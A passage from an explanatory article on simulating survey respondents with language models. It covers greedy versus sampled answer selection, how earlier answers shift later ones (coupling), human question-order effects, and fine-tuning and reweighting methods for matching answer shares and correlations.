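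Experiments suggest that such reversals happen only when the options are closely matched. In their study of requested probabilities, which used repeated sampled calls, Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words with equal probability. It picked the test word 75.5% of the time when that word came first and 62.6% when it came second. When they lowered the requested probability for that word to 49%, the model never picked it, even in first position.

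*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 33 answers to each question from each model, 21 with the options in one order and 12 with them reversed. All 33 answers were identical in 82.7% of question-model pairs, and the average preference for the first option was 2.1 percentage points. Reversing the options would add no variety to a chain on most such questions, though it could decide the answer on the few close ones.

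In longer texts, changing one token can change the final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, replaced one token at a time with a probable alternative, and sampled new continuations. For one trivia question, most continuations named the correct actress until the 34th token of a greedily chosen answer, after which most named a wrong one. The study used mainly reasoning tasks, so it does not show how often a chain of survey answers would split this way.

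### A forced first answer

The researcher can also write the first answer into the history instead of letting the model choose it. Armstrong does this in experiments on pairs of questions, trying both Yes and No as the first answer and asking each pair in both orders so that each question has its answer forced. With n yes/no questions, forcing the first answer gives up to 2n starting conditions.

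This kind of variety is easier to interpret. A chain that starts from a forced Yes shows the model's most likely answers for someone who said Yes, and the researcher can set the proportion of such chains from a real survey. But the later answers still follow the stepwise rule. In the worked example, forcing Yes on either question leads to (Yes, Yes) and forcing No leads to (No, No), so no chain produces a mixed profile. If the researcher forces Yes on question 1 in 55% of chains, that question has the correct share of Yes answers, but question 2 also gets 55% when it should get 35%.

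Forcing more answers raises the limit on distinct profiles. Ten forced yes/no answers allow 1,024 profiles, but the researcher must get those ten answers for every respondent from another source. The model may also be very unlikely to produce some of these combinations itself, and its later probabilities may be less trustworthy after them.

### Personas

A persona changes the description of the respondent at the top of the prompt. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) uses the simplest form, giving the model a question, its options and a person's demographic profile, and taking the most probable answer. Differences between chains then reflect what the model associates with different groups, which is much closer to what a survey researcher wants than differences caused by shuffling a list.

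Variety within a group is still missing. Suppose three quarters of the personas would say Yes with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.4. The correct overall share of Yes answers is 55%, but maximum-probability selection reports 75% because it records Yes for everyone in the first group and No for everyone in the second. If every persona leaned slightly towards Yes, it would report 100%. Adding details can make every persona different, but a detail changes the recorded answer only if it changes which option is more probable. Selecting answers this way could worsen language models' tendency to flatten differences within identity groups, which *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work.

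### When the rule is a reasonable choice

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, says researchers usually choose the most probable answer because doing so is efficient and gives deterministic output. Each starting condition needs only one chain, and another researcher with the same model and prompts should get the same profiles, apart from rounding. Comparisons are also simple without sampling noise. If two chains differ only in the order of the options, that order must explain any difference in their answers.

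Choosing the most probable answer is also the best way to guess one person's answer. If the model is right that people with a certain description say Yes 55% of the time, always guessing Yes is correct 55% of the time. Sampling the guess from the model's probabilities is correct 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). In practice the advantage can disappear. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) uses maximum-probability selection by default to predict individuals' answers from their profiles. On a task about political parties, switching to sampling at temperature 0.6 changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points in all 18 comparisons, and sometimes improved it.

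In population estimates, maximum-probability selection replaces random error with a fixed error. With 100 sampled chains, the Yes share on question 2 in the worked example would typically miss the model's true figure of 35% by about 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 chains by about 1.5. Maximum-probability selection with a coin toss for the order misses it by 15 points, and adding chains does not reduce that error. Libovický adds that the selected sequence may not be typical of what a model produces, and treats each sampled conversation as equivalent to one respondent.

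Reproducibility does not require the rule either. A researcher who samples can save the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, although rounding can still make runs differ. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling where the budget allows, and 32-bit calculations for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

Short questionnaires allow a third approach, which Kang uses for pairs of questions. The researcher forces every possible earlier answer in turn, reads the model's probabilities at each step, and multiplies them to get the joint distribution for that question order. The result covers every answer profile and has no sampling noise. Two yes/no questions need three prompts, but the number roughly doubles with each added question, so ten questions need 1,023 prompts and 25 are impractical.

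## How one answer moves the next

In the worked example, a Yes to question 1 raised the probability of a Yes to question 2 from 11% to 55% because of how the invented table of joint probabilities was set up. Real language models also change their later answers in response to earlier ones, but the strength and even the direction of the effect vary greatly between models.

### Measuring the effect

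Coupling is the change in the log-odds of a later answer when the researcher switches an earlier answer from No to Yes. For a first question q₁ with answer a₁ and a second question q₂, Armstrong defines it as

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No),

where ℓ is the log-odds of Yes. A positive coupling means that a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely, and a negative one means that it makes a second Yes less likely. In the worked example, ℓ is 0.18 after a Yes and −2.08 after a No, so the coupling is 2.26.

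A simulation may need a coupling to be accurate. In the first of the two invented towns, 80% of churchgoers and 20% of other people want the shops closed on Sundays, so an accurate simulation of that town needs a coupling of ln 4 − ln ¼, or about 2.77. An accurate simulation of the second town needs a coupling of zero.

If a model had one joint distribution for both question orders, the coupling would also be the same in both directions. It would equal

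ln [P(Yes, Yes) × P(No, No) / (P(Yes, No) × P(No, Yes))],

which doesn't change when the two questions swap places. A model whose coupling differs between the two orders therefore has no single joint distribution behind its answers.

Armstrong measured coupling in 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with between 0.5 billion and about 73 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned and three were base models. The questions concerned 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each category had six yes/no questions. For activities, these were whether the activity was a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Asking every pair of questions about an entity in both orders gave 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total. All 3,600 pairs come from only 24 question wordings, which limits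 their variety.

In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points.

Surprisingly, a first Yes usually made a second Yes less likely in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, where fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. In the three base models, 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings make sense, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit should be less inclined to call it a vegetable. But the questions alone can't explain why the positive share was 12% in one model and 100% in another, because every model received the same pairs.

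### When the recorded answer changes

Selecting the most probable answer gives Yes whenever the log-odds of Yes are above zero. A coupling with an earlier answer therefore changes the recorded answer only if it moves the log-odds across zero.

| Coupling | Log-odds after No, after Yes | Probability of Yes after No, after Yes | Answer selected after No, after Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1, 1 | 27%, 73% | No, Yes |
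| 2 | 2, 4 | 88%, 98% | Yes, Yes |
| 0.2 | −0.1, 0.1 | 47.5%, 52.5% | No, Yes |

A coupling of 2 can leave the recorded answer unchanged, while a coupling of 0.2 can reverse it. If the answers were sampled, the same three couplings would raise the share of Yes answers by 46, 10 and 5 percentage points.

Many answers in Armstrong's experiment were far from this threshold. In about two thirds of the test pairs for instruction-tuned models, the model gave its preferred answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question alone. The log-odds of such an answer are at least 4.6 from zero. If a first Yes and a first No moved them by equal amounts in opposite directions, reversing the answer would take a coupling of more than 9.2.

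A large coupling also adds no variety by itself. If the first answer is Yes in every chain, the model never answers the second question after a No. Some difference in the starting conditions must first produce different answers, and coupling can then spread that difference to later questions.

Small couplings may still have a large effect if they accumulate. Armstrong's experiment uses only one earlier answer, so it does not test whether the effects of several answers add up. If they do, then with four questions and a coupling of 1 between every pair, each earlier Yes adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each earlier No subtracts 0.5.

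| Question | Log-odds when asked alone | Asked in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Asked in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2, Yes | −1.3, No |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.1, Yes | −1.4, No |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.2, Yes | −1.3, No |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.3, Yes | −1.2, No |

The model leans towards No on three of the four questions when each is asked alone, but it answers Yes to all four in a chain that begins with question 1. If the model samples its answers, only about 9% of chains in that order would be all Yes, and about 38% of chains in the reverse order would be all No.

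Negative couplings can make the answers alternate. If each question had log-odds of 0.2 for Yes when asked alone and every coupling were −1, choosing the more probable answer each time would give Yes, No, Yes, No. Such a respondent would look undecided, although the model leans toward Yes on every question when it is asked alone.

### What an answer leaves in the model's internal state

A language model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Armstrong took this list at the first answer and subtracted the version for No from the version for Yes. The paper calls the difference a commitment direction, which can be pictured as an arrow from No to Yes. Each question has its own direction, which Armstrong calculated before the model had seen the second question.

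Two questions tend to have higher coupling when their arrows point in more similar directions. Armstrong used half of the entities to choose the layer and the other half to test this prediction. Across the 22 models, the rank correlation between arrow similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the question pairs in the same order. Similar wording explains only part of this correlation, which still ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions and of the model's internal states just before the answer.

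The prediction was better for larger models but worse for uncertain answers. Among instruction-tuned models, the average correlation was 0.75 when the model was at least 99% sure of its answer to the second question asked alone, and 0.53 when it was less than 90% sure. The arrows are therefore least informative about the answers that an earlier answer can most easily reverse.

To test whether the arrows cause the effect, Armstrong estimated a single direction that the questions share and removed it from the model's internal states across a range of layers. No model kept more than 17% of its coupling, even when Armstrong analysed confident and uncertain answers separately. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left most or all of the coupling intact.

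After Armstrong removed the direction, leaving the first token of the prompt untouched, 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. But the removal reversed 34% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's when each question was asked alone, with no earlier answer in the prompt. In at least those two models, the direction also carries part of a general leaning towards Yes or No.

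Instruction tuning changed how this direction affected later answers. Armstrong pushed the internal state of the first answer a fixed distance from No towards Yes and recorded how the second answer changed. In the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, no question moved towards No on average. In the instruction-tuned versions, 49% of questions did for Mistral-7B and 14% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 21% to 43%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later instruction-tuned release built on the same Qwen3-4B base, reached 96%, so the result depends heavily on the specific training a model receives.

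The opening instruction can also reverse the effect. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a randomly selected adult, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling. When the instruction described a helpful assistant instead, 81% did. In the five other models Armstrong tested this way, the share changed by at most 17 percentage points. A persona may therefore alter both a model's answers and how they affect one another, so a coupling measured under one persona may not hold under another.

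### Longer histories in personality tests

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied much longer histories. They gave seven models, all now long superseded, a 120-item personality test with and without the answer history. Each item described a trait or habit, and the model chose one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Except when testing the effect of temperature, they set it to 0, which for these short answers is close to always choosing the most probable option.

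Keeping the history usually made repeated runs more alike. When the order of the options changed between three runs, GPT-4-Turbo received the same score in all three on 91% of items with the history and 45% without it. A stable personality could explain this, but so could repetition, because the option order stayed fixed within each run and a model that settled on one option early and repeated it would also look consistent.

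Including the history can also make runs less alike. When the researchers varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, the share of items on which Llama-3.1-8B received the same score in all three runs fell from 40% without the history to 24% with it, plausibly because early random differences affected later answers.

In another experiment, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history by recording "neither accurate nor inaccurate" as the answer to every previous item. The models had originally chosen that option two or three times in 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

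The same two models were also the most sensitive to question order, especially when the researchers grouped the items by trait. The GPT models kept similar personality scores in every order, but they changed the most when the researchers added a history. So stable scores across question orders don't show that the history has little influence.

Answers before the most recent one also affect the next. Sandhan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only its latest few answers, and the more of them they included, the closer its scores came to those from the full history. Measuring the effect of one answer at a time, as Armstrong did, may therefore miss much of what happens late in a long questionnaire.

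### Question order in people

People's answers also depend on what an interviewer has just asked. In the 1997 Gallup poll, Bill Clinton's honesty rating rose by 7 points when his question followed the one about Al Gore. Kang reports that Gore's rating fell from 68% to 60% when his question came second. The gap between their ratings shrank from 18 points when each man was asked about first to 3 points when each was asked about second. Survey researchers call this assimilation, because the second answer moves towards the first.

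*Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes another example, from a US poll in December 2008. When pollsters asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, 78% said they were dissatisfied. The figure was 88% when the question came immediately after one about George W. Bush's performance as president.

In a contrast effect, the second answer moves away from the first. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, discusses an experiment in which respondents were less likely to support abortion for a woman who wants no more children if they had first been asked about abortion in the case of a birth defect. Most people accepted the birth defect as a reason, and the more general reason may have seemed weaker by comparison.

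Smith mainly argues that the effect of question order often depends on how the person answered the earlier question. He found this in four of the six examples he examined. Married people reported greater general happiness when asked about their marriage first, but mainly if they called their marriage very happy. In two examples, the effect reversed among people whose earlier answer was at one extreme.

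Smith found a similar effect in a 1982 experiment on compulsory national service. When interviewers asked about service for young men first, 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured it for men, compared with 33.1% when they asked about young women first. Depending on how he grouped the answers, all or most of the change occurred among people who opposed service for women. Having just rejected it for women, they may have felt that fairness required them to reject it for men too.

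The abortion experiment showed no such dependence. Support for the general reason fell among both people who accepted abortion for a birth defect and those who did not. Coupling would not measure an effect like this, because it compares two prompts that both contain the earlier question. If a model lowered its second answer by the same amount after a Yes and after a No, its coupling would be zero.

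Coupling is also harder to measure in people. An interviewer can't choose a respondent's first answer, and people who answer Yes already differ from those who answer No. With a language model, the researcher can change the recorded answer and keep everything else the same.

Order effects are also fairly uncommon when people answer ordinary questionnaires. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, compared randomly assigned versions of a long-running US survey that placed many questions in different contexts. After adjusting for the sample design, he found that 2.8% of 502 variables in 1988 and 3.2% of 442 in 1989 differed significantly between versions. After examining each candidate question, he judged that 11 or 12 showed real effects. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no order effect in a German experiment that asked 874 people two questions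 about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

In the small Qwen3 model that Kang tested, the shifts were often far larger than the 7 and 8 points in the Clinton and Gore poll. Reversing the order changed the probability of Yes on at least one question by more than 17 percentage points in 14 of the 18 question pairs, and by more than 50 points in six. Ten of the pairs came from classic surveys, many of them already used to study question order, so they are not a typical questionnaire.

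The pattern also differed from the human one. In that poll, reversing the order changed how many people trusted each man, but the share who gave different answers about the two hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Kang cites earlier research that found that this regularity, known as the QQ equality, holds approximately in 72 human datasets. In Kang's model, the share giving different answers changed by more than 2 percentage points between the two orders in 13 of 18 pairs.

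Models don't reliably reproduce other human survey biases either. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen et al., 2024) sampled answers from nine models to test for five known effects of question wording and answer options. None matched the human pattern on all five. All nine also changed their answers significantly in response to typing errors or scrambled letters, which people tend to read past.

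### Why earlier answers matter

One explanation is that the model uses the earlier answers to infer what kind of person is speaking. Its training text comes from many writers, and predicting the next words is easier with some idea of who wrote the previous ones. In the first invented town, a respondent who attends religious services probably also wants the shops closed. A model that had learned this pattern would give correlated answers to the two questions, as a survey researcher wants.

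Models sometimes answer as a speaker suggested by their prompt. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, placed an encyclopaedia paragraph before political statements and asked for the model's opinion. After a paragraph about heavy metal, a Llama model modified to refuse less often began one reply with "As a metalhead". After a paragraph about sinks, it described itself in one reply as a sink. The context in this study was a description, however, rather than a series of survey answers.

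Armstrong's results only partly fit this explanation. The similarity between two questions' arrows predicts their coupling, so the content of both questions seems to matter. But the sign of the coupling depended mainly on the second question. In 19 of the 20 models where Armstrong measured it, the second question's response to the fixed push predicted the coupling, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.95. How strongly the first answer pointed along the shared direction predicted little. An effect that depends mainly on the second question will often differ when the order is reversed, whereas inference from one consistent picture of the population would give the same coupling in both orders.

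Another explanation is that the model tends to give answers consistent with its earlier ones. People in its training text often avoid contradicting themselves, and chatbot training may reward coherent conversations. Armstrong's prompts contained no instruction to be consistent, and negatively coupled answers can still be consistent in content, as with the tomato. However, a tendency toward consistency can't easily explain why the opening instruction changed the share of positive couplings from 12% to 81%, because whether two answers contradict each other doesn't depend on whether a survey respondent or an assistant gives them.

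Armstrong's pairs cannot cleanly separate consistency from inference about the speaker, because both questions in a pair always concern the same entity. A better test would use questions whose answers are correlated among people but logically unrelated, such as favourite sport and view on taxes. If the first answer still affected the second, that would favour inference about the speaker, since neither answer could contradict the other.

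The simplest explanation is copying, in which the model repeats a recent answer regardless of the question. Qwen3-0.6B fits this well, since every pair had a positive coupling and the average change in probability was 71 points. The three base models also show signs of copying, since ten attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) were enough to reproduce the whole effect in each model. In instruction-tuned models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of the effect.

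The effect of false histories in Sandhan and colleagues' personality test could be further evidence of copying, especially in the two models that switched completely, but the models could also have inferred the speaker's habits. A respondent who has answered "neither accurate nor inaccurate" dozens of times will probably do so again, so a model that inferred this habit would also repeat the answer. Changing which letter stands for which answer from question to question would help separate the two explanations, because repeating the letter would then mean choosing a different answer.

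Kang did test the effect of letters, but by swapping the meanings of A and B for a whole conversation. For one pair, the probability of giving different answers differed between the two orders by −56 percentage points with one assignment and +92 with the other. The letters clearly mattered, but this could reflect a preference for one letter as well as copying.

Kang also shows mathematically that copying can produce order effects like those seen in people. Suppose a respondent repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. With r = 0.4, Gore's rating would fall from 68% to about 61% after the Clinton question, and Clinton's would rise from 50% to about 57% after the Gore question. Both figures are within a point of the Gallup results. But this copying model also predicts that 30% of people would give different answers about the two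 men, and only about 22% did. It also predicts larger shifts when the two questions' original ratings are further apart, but Kang cites an analysis of human surveys in which the size of the shift was almost unrelated to that gap, with a correlation of 0.04.

Copying therefore best explains the effect in Qwen3-0.6B and plausibly explains much of it in the base models. It can't be the main cause in the instruction-tuned models where a first Yes usually makes a second Yes less likely. Those models respond to something about the question and the prompt, but the evidence does not yet show that they infer what a particular kind of person would say.

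## Effects on answer shares and on correlations between answers

Because each answer moves the next, an answer history can change two properties of a generated sample: the answer shares and the correlations between answers. One can be accurate while the other is wrong. In the first invented town, half the people attend services, and 80% of churchgoers and 20% of other people want the shops closed on Sundays. Suppose a model has learned those last two percentages exactly but answers Yes to the first question 60% of the time. In sampled chains, the Yes share on the second question is then

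0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56,

although it should be 0.50. The link between the two answers is correct, but it has carried the error on the first question into the second. Independent questioning would keep the errors separate, at the price of losing the link.

### One conversation with 143 questions

Libovický measured both properties in chains from models without any survey training. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 World Values Survey questions in each conversation, so each answer was conditioned on all the earlier ones. The questions were worded impersonally, with "human life" instead of "your life", to make refusals less likely. The models were given no personas, and each conversation counted as one respondent.

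The study compared always choosing the most probable token with sampling at temperature 0.7 from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. It also compared short numerical answers with answers that followed written reasoning.

To measure error on single questions, Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model's answers and the human averages. The same calculation gives 0.009 between the US and the UK, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

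The self-correlation distance measures how much the correlations between answers differ between the survey and the model. Libovický correlated every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across conversations for the model, and put each set of correlations in a table. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables. The same formula applied to a single table gives its norm, which is high when answers are strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively. The published norms must include some rescaling, because the 143 diagonal entries, which all equal 1, would alone give a norm of about 12. The norms are therefore useful only for comparison.

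These are the results for English prompts and US respondents, whose own correlation norm is 1.66.

| Model | Answer format | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | Correlation norm, sampled | Self-correlation distance, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Short | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Short | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
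| Mistral | Reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Short | 0.165 | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM | Reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Short | 0.082 | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

Sampling came closer to the human averages than greedy selection in all eight comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from averaging itself, because the average of many sampled answers can fall between two options, as human averages usually do, while a single greedy answer cannot.

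Libovický also calculated the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. According to the paper's text, the divergence is often two to three times higher with sampling, but in the paper's reported values for these eight comparisons, it is lower with sampling in seven. The exception is Llama 3 with short answers, where it is 2.99 with sampling against 1.71.

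Greedy selection has no correlations because one starting condition produces only one profile, and a correlation needs answers that vary. Correlations could be computed across greedy chains from different starting conditions, and in the earlier two-question example the correlation was far too strong, but Libovický did not run such chains.

Mistral with reasoning and sampling matched the average American on most questions, but its simulated respondents' answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than Americans' answers are. Its squared difference of 0.022 was the lowest of all and equals the gap between the UK and Czechia. However, its norm was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans, and its self-correlation distance of 1.62 was well above the largest distance between any two countries, 0.95.

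Two of the eight norms were below the American figure and two were only slightly above it, so not every model was too rigid. Llama 3 with reasoning had a norm of 1.70, almost exactly the American figure, but its self-correlation distance was 1.29. Its correlations were about as strong as people's but were between the wrong pairs of questions.

Across all languages and countries, setups with a smaller squared difference tended to have a larger self-correlation distance (correlation −0.39). The negative correlation came from Mistral (−0.66) and Llama 3 (−0.37). In Qwen and EuroLLM the relationship was weakly positive, so greater accuracy on single questions does not always come with less accurate correlations between answers.

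Although Libovický did not test independent questioning, the design shows where the correlations came from. Every conversation began with the same prompt and no persona. Without a history, the answers would have been unrelated across runs except by chance, so any real correlation had to pass through it. (Chance matters a little: with 100 conversations, two unrelated answers typically show a correlation of about 0.1 in one direction or the other.)

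The excess correlation was largest among neighbouring questions about national pride and cultural identity. Neighbouring questions often share a response scale as well as a topic, so a model that repeated its previous number would produce the same pattern as one that simulated a person with consistently patriotic views.

### Excessive correlations without a history

Personas can also make answers too strongly correlated. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models personas that included party and ideology, and compared their sampled answers with three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did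 among people. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered all the questions in one reply, so the influence of earlier answers on later ones may have contributed.

Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented backstories all weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. With these remedies, the agreement between a Qwen persona's repeated answers fell to 33–59% of the human level. A realistic correlation norm can therefore arise because random noise cancels out excessive consistency between issues. Libovický's measure cannot detect this, because it uses each conversation only once.

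A method can also improve answer shares without improving correlations when the model sees none of its earlier answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on Reddit posts from eleven social groups. Both were sampled on 193 World Values Survey questions, each asked independently. The comparison left out teenagers, who are not represented in the survey data. OpinionGPT had more accurate answer shares for eight of the remaining ten groups. Persona prompting was slightly better at reproducing which questions go together, with a correlation of 0.16 between its pattern and the human one, against 0.09 for OpinionGPT. The patterns in two random halves of the human data had a correlation of 0.999.

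Those figures describe correlations between the average answers of the ten groups, because asking each question independently produces no individual respondents whose answers could be correlated. Williams and colleagues suggest creating such respondents by conditioning each answer on the previous ones.

### Adding a generated answer to the history

Testing whether a generated answer improves the next one requires adding it while keeping everything else the same. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, did this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They took sets of three two-option questions from the American Trends Panel and used real answer shares for the first question. In one version, Jev predicted the second and third answers each from the first alone. In the other, it predicted the third answer from both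 the first and its own second answer. Wu and Xiao calculated the probabilities of all eight possible answer combinations by multiplication, so neither greedy selection nor sampling noise affected the comparison.

The longer history reduced the total variation distance to the human joint distribution from 15.3% to 13.5% for questions about investments, credit-card debt and car loans, but increased it from 23.1% to 30.7% for three questions about race. For questions about savings, retirement accounts and medical debt, the difference was too small to distinguish from variation in Jev's output.

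Even in the improved case, Jev's chains gave too few people both credit-card debt and a car loan, the combination a lender would care about most. The share was 16.1%, compared with 28.0% in the survey.

Reversing the order of the second and third questions also changed the result. In the race case, the results from the two orders differed by 11.9% of the probability, so at least one must be wrong by at least half that, or about 6%, whatever the real population looks like. This check needs no human answers, so it is useful before a survey is available. But passing it doesn't show that a method is accurate. Predicting the answers separately gives the same result in either order, and in the race case that result was still 23.1% away from the human data.

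### Training on complete questionnaires

Huang and colleagues trained models on the answers of real respondents, whereas the models above had to infer how people's answers go together. One training set held 28,268 respondents' answers to the 21-item Human Values Scale from the European Social Survey, the same scale that GPT-3 had answered in 2022. The other held 12,000 respondents' answers to 12 questions from an international survey about how effective teachers feel in the classroom.

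The paper compares several training methods. Single-question fine-tuning teaches the model to predict one answer from the respondent's background. Sequential fine-tuning also gives the model the respondent's earlier answers, with the questions in a fixed order. These are the real person's answers during training and the model's own answers when it generates a questionnaire. The full method, FR-LLM, combines a single-question model with a separately trained model of whole questionnaires. All these methods sample their answers.

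Huang and colleagues measured the links between answers with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far answers to related questions rise and fall together. For r questions,

α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of their total).

It is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly associated. The measure for answer shares was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and runs from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (no overlap).

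The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B on the European Social Survey, with the tested topics left out of the training data. Lower is better in every column, and the last column compares combinations of answers within each topic.

| Method | Error in alpha | Divergence, single questions | Divergence, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Single-question fine-tuning | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
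| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| FR-LLM | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

Two surveys, two models and three tests of new topics or countries gave 12 settings. Sequential fine-tuning produced a smaller error in alpha than single-question fine-tuning in all 12, but less accurate single-question answer shares in 11.

Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depended on the survey. The divergence for combinations of answers reflects errors in both the shares and the correlations. On that measure, sequential fine-tuning was worse than single-question fine-tuning in all six European Social Survey settings and better in all six teacher settings. The teachers' answers were probably more strongly correlated, since treating them as independent led to errors in alpha of 0.64 to 0.83, so conditioning on earlier answers could help more.

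In both Libovický's study and Huang and colleagues' study, the setup with the most accurate answer shares did not have the most accurate correlations. Libovický used models that had not been trained on questionnaires and always conditioned each answer on the earlier ones. The model with the most accurate shares had correlations that were much too strong. Huang and colleagues added the earlier answers to models trained on real questionnaires, which made the correlations more accurate and the shares less accurate. Neither study measured correlations under greedy decoding, because Libovický's greedy runs did not vary and Huang and colleagues sampled every answer.

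Errors carried forward, as in the example of the two towns, could explain part of the harm, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. Their other results suggest that the harm depends heavily on how the model learns to use the history. The questionnaire model inside FR-LLM also conditions on earlier answers, but it learns from each respondent's whole questionnaire, with the questions in random order. In the setting shown above, its divergence on single questions was 0.027 before any correction, much closer to single-question fine-tuning (0.024) than to sequential fine-tuning (0.044). Its error in alpha was 0.076. In this setting, the only one where they reported the comparison, most of the trade-off had therefore disappeared before FR-LLM's final step.

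FR-LLM had the lowest error in alpha and the lowest divergence for combinations of answers in all 12 settings. It also worked with less data. After training on 1,000 respondents, its error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for single-question fine-tuning, and the two methods' answer shares were equally accurate.

The practical benefit over simpler chains is less certain. In a small consumer survey, Huang and colleagues used generated answers about spending and purchase frequency to choose a price and a stock level, then calculated the profit using 97 real respondents. FR-LLM's answers led to the highest profit, but the difference from sequential fine-tuning was within sampling error.

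### Reweighting whole questionnaires

FR-LLM's last step corrects the answer shares without changing any answers. It weights some generated questionnaires more than others so that the shares match a target. The chains described at the start of this section, with 60% churchgoers instead of 50%, illustrate this.

| Services, Sunday closing | Generated | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
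| Yes, Yes | 48 | 0.83 | 40 |
| Yes, No | 12 | 0.83 | 10 |
| No, Yes | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| No, No | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |

Counting each churchgoer as 50/60 of a person and each non-churchgoer as 50/40 restores the first town exactly. The Yes share on Sunday closing also returns to 50%, because its error came entirely from the first question.

Changing individual answers instead would weaken the coupling between them. Suppose the researcher turned ten randomly chosen churchgoers into non-churchgoers without changing their answers about shops. On average, the four counts would become 40, 10, 16 and 34. The first question would have the right share, but the second would still have 56% Yes, and the coupling would fall from 2.77 to 2.14.

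When several questions need correcting, the researcher adjusts the weights for the first question, then for the second, and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the shares match. This procedure is called iterative proportional fitting. The final weight of a questionnaire is a product with one factor for each answer:

w(a₁, …, aₙ) = w₁(a₁) × w₂(a₂) × … × wₙ(aₙ).

The result is the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence among all those with the required shares. With two questions, reweighting doesn't change the coupling, because each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the ratio that defines it, and so cancels. With more questions, the same holds for any two of them when the other answers are fixed. Ordinary correlations can shift a little. If the target for Sunday closing in the first town were 40% instead of 50%, reweighting would keep the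 coupling at 2.77 but lower the correlation from 0.60 to about 0.58.

In FR-LLM, the questionnaire model generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each respondent's background. The program pools them by characteristics such as country, gender and age, reweights each pool, and draws the final questionnaires from it.

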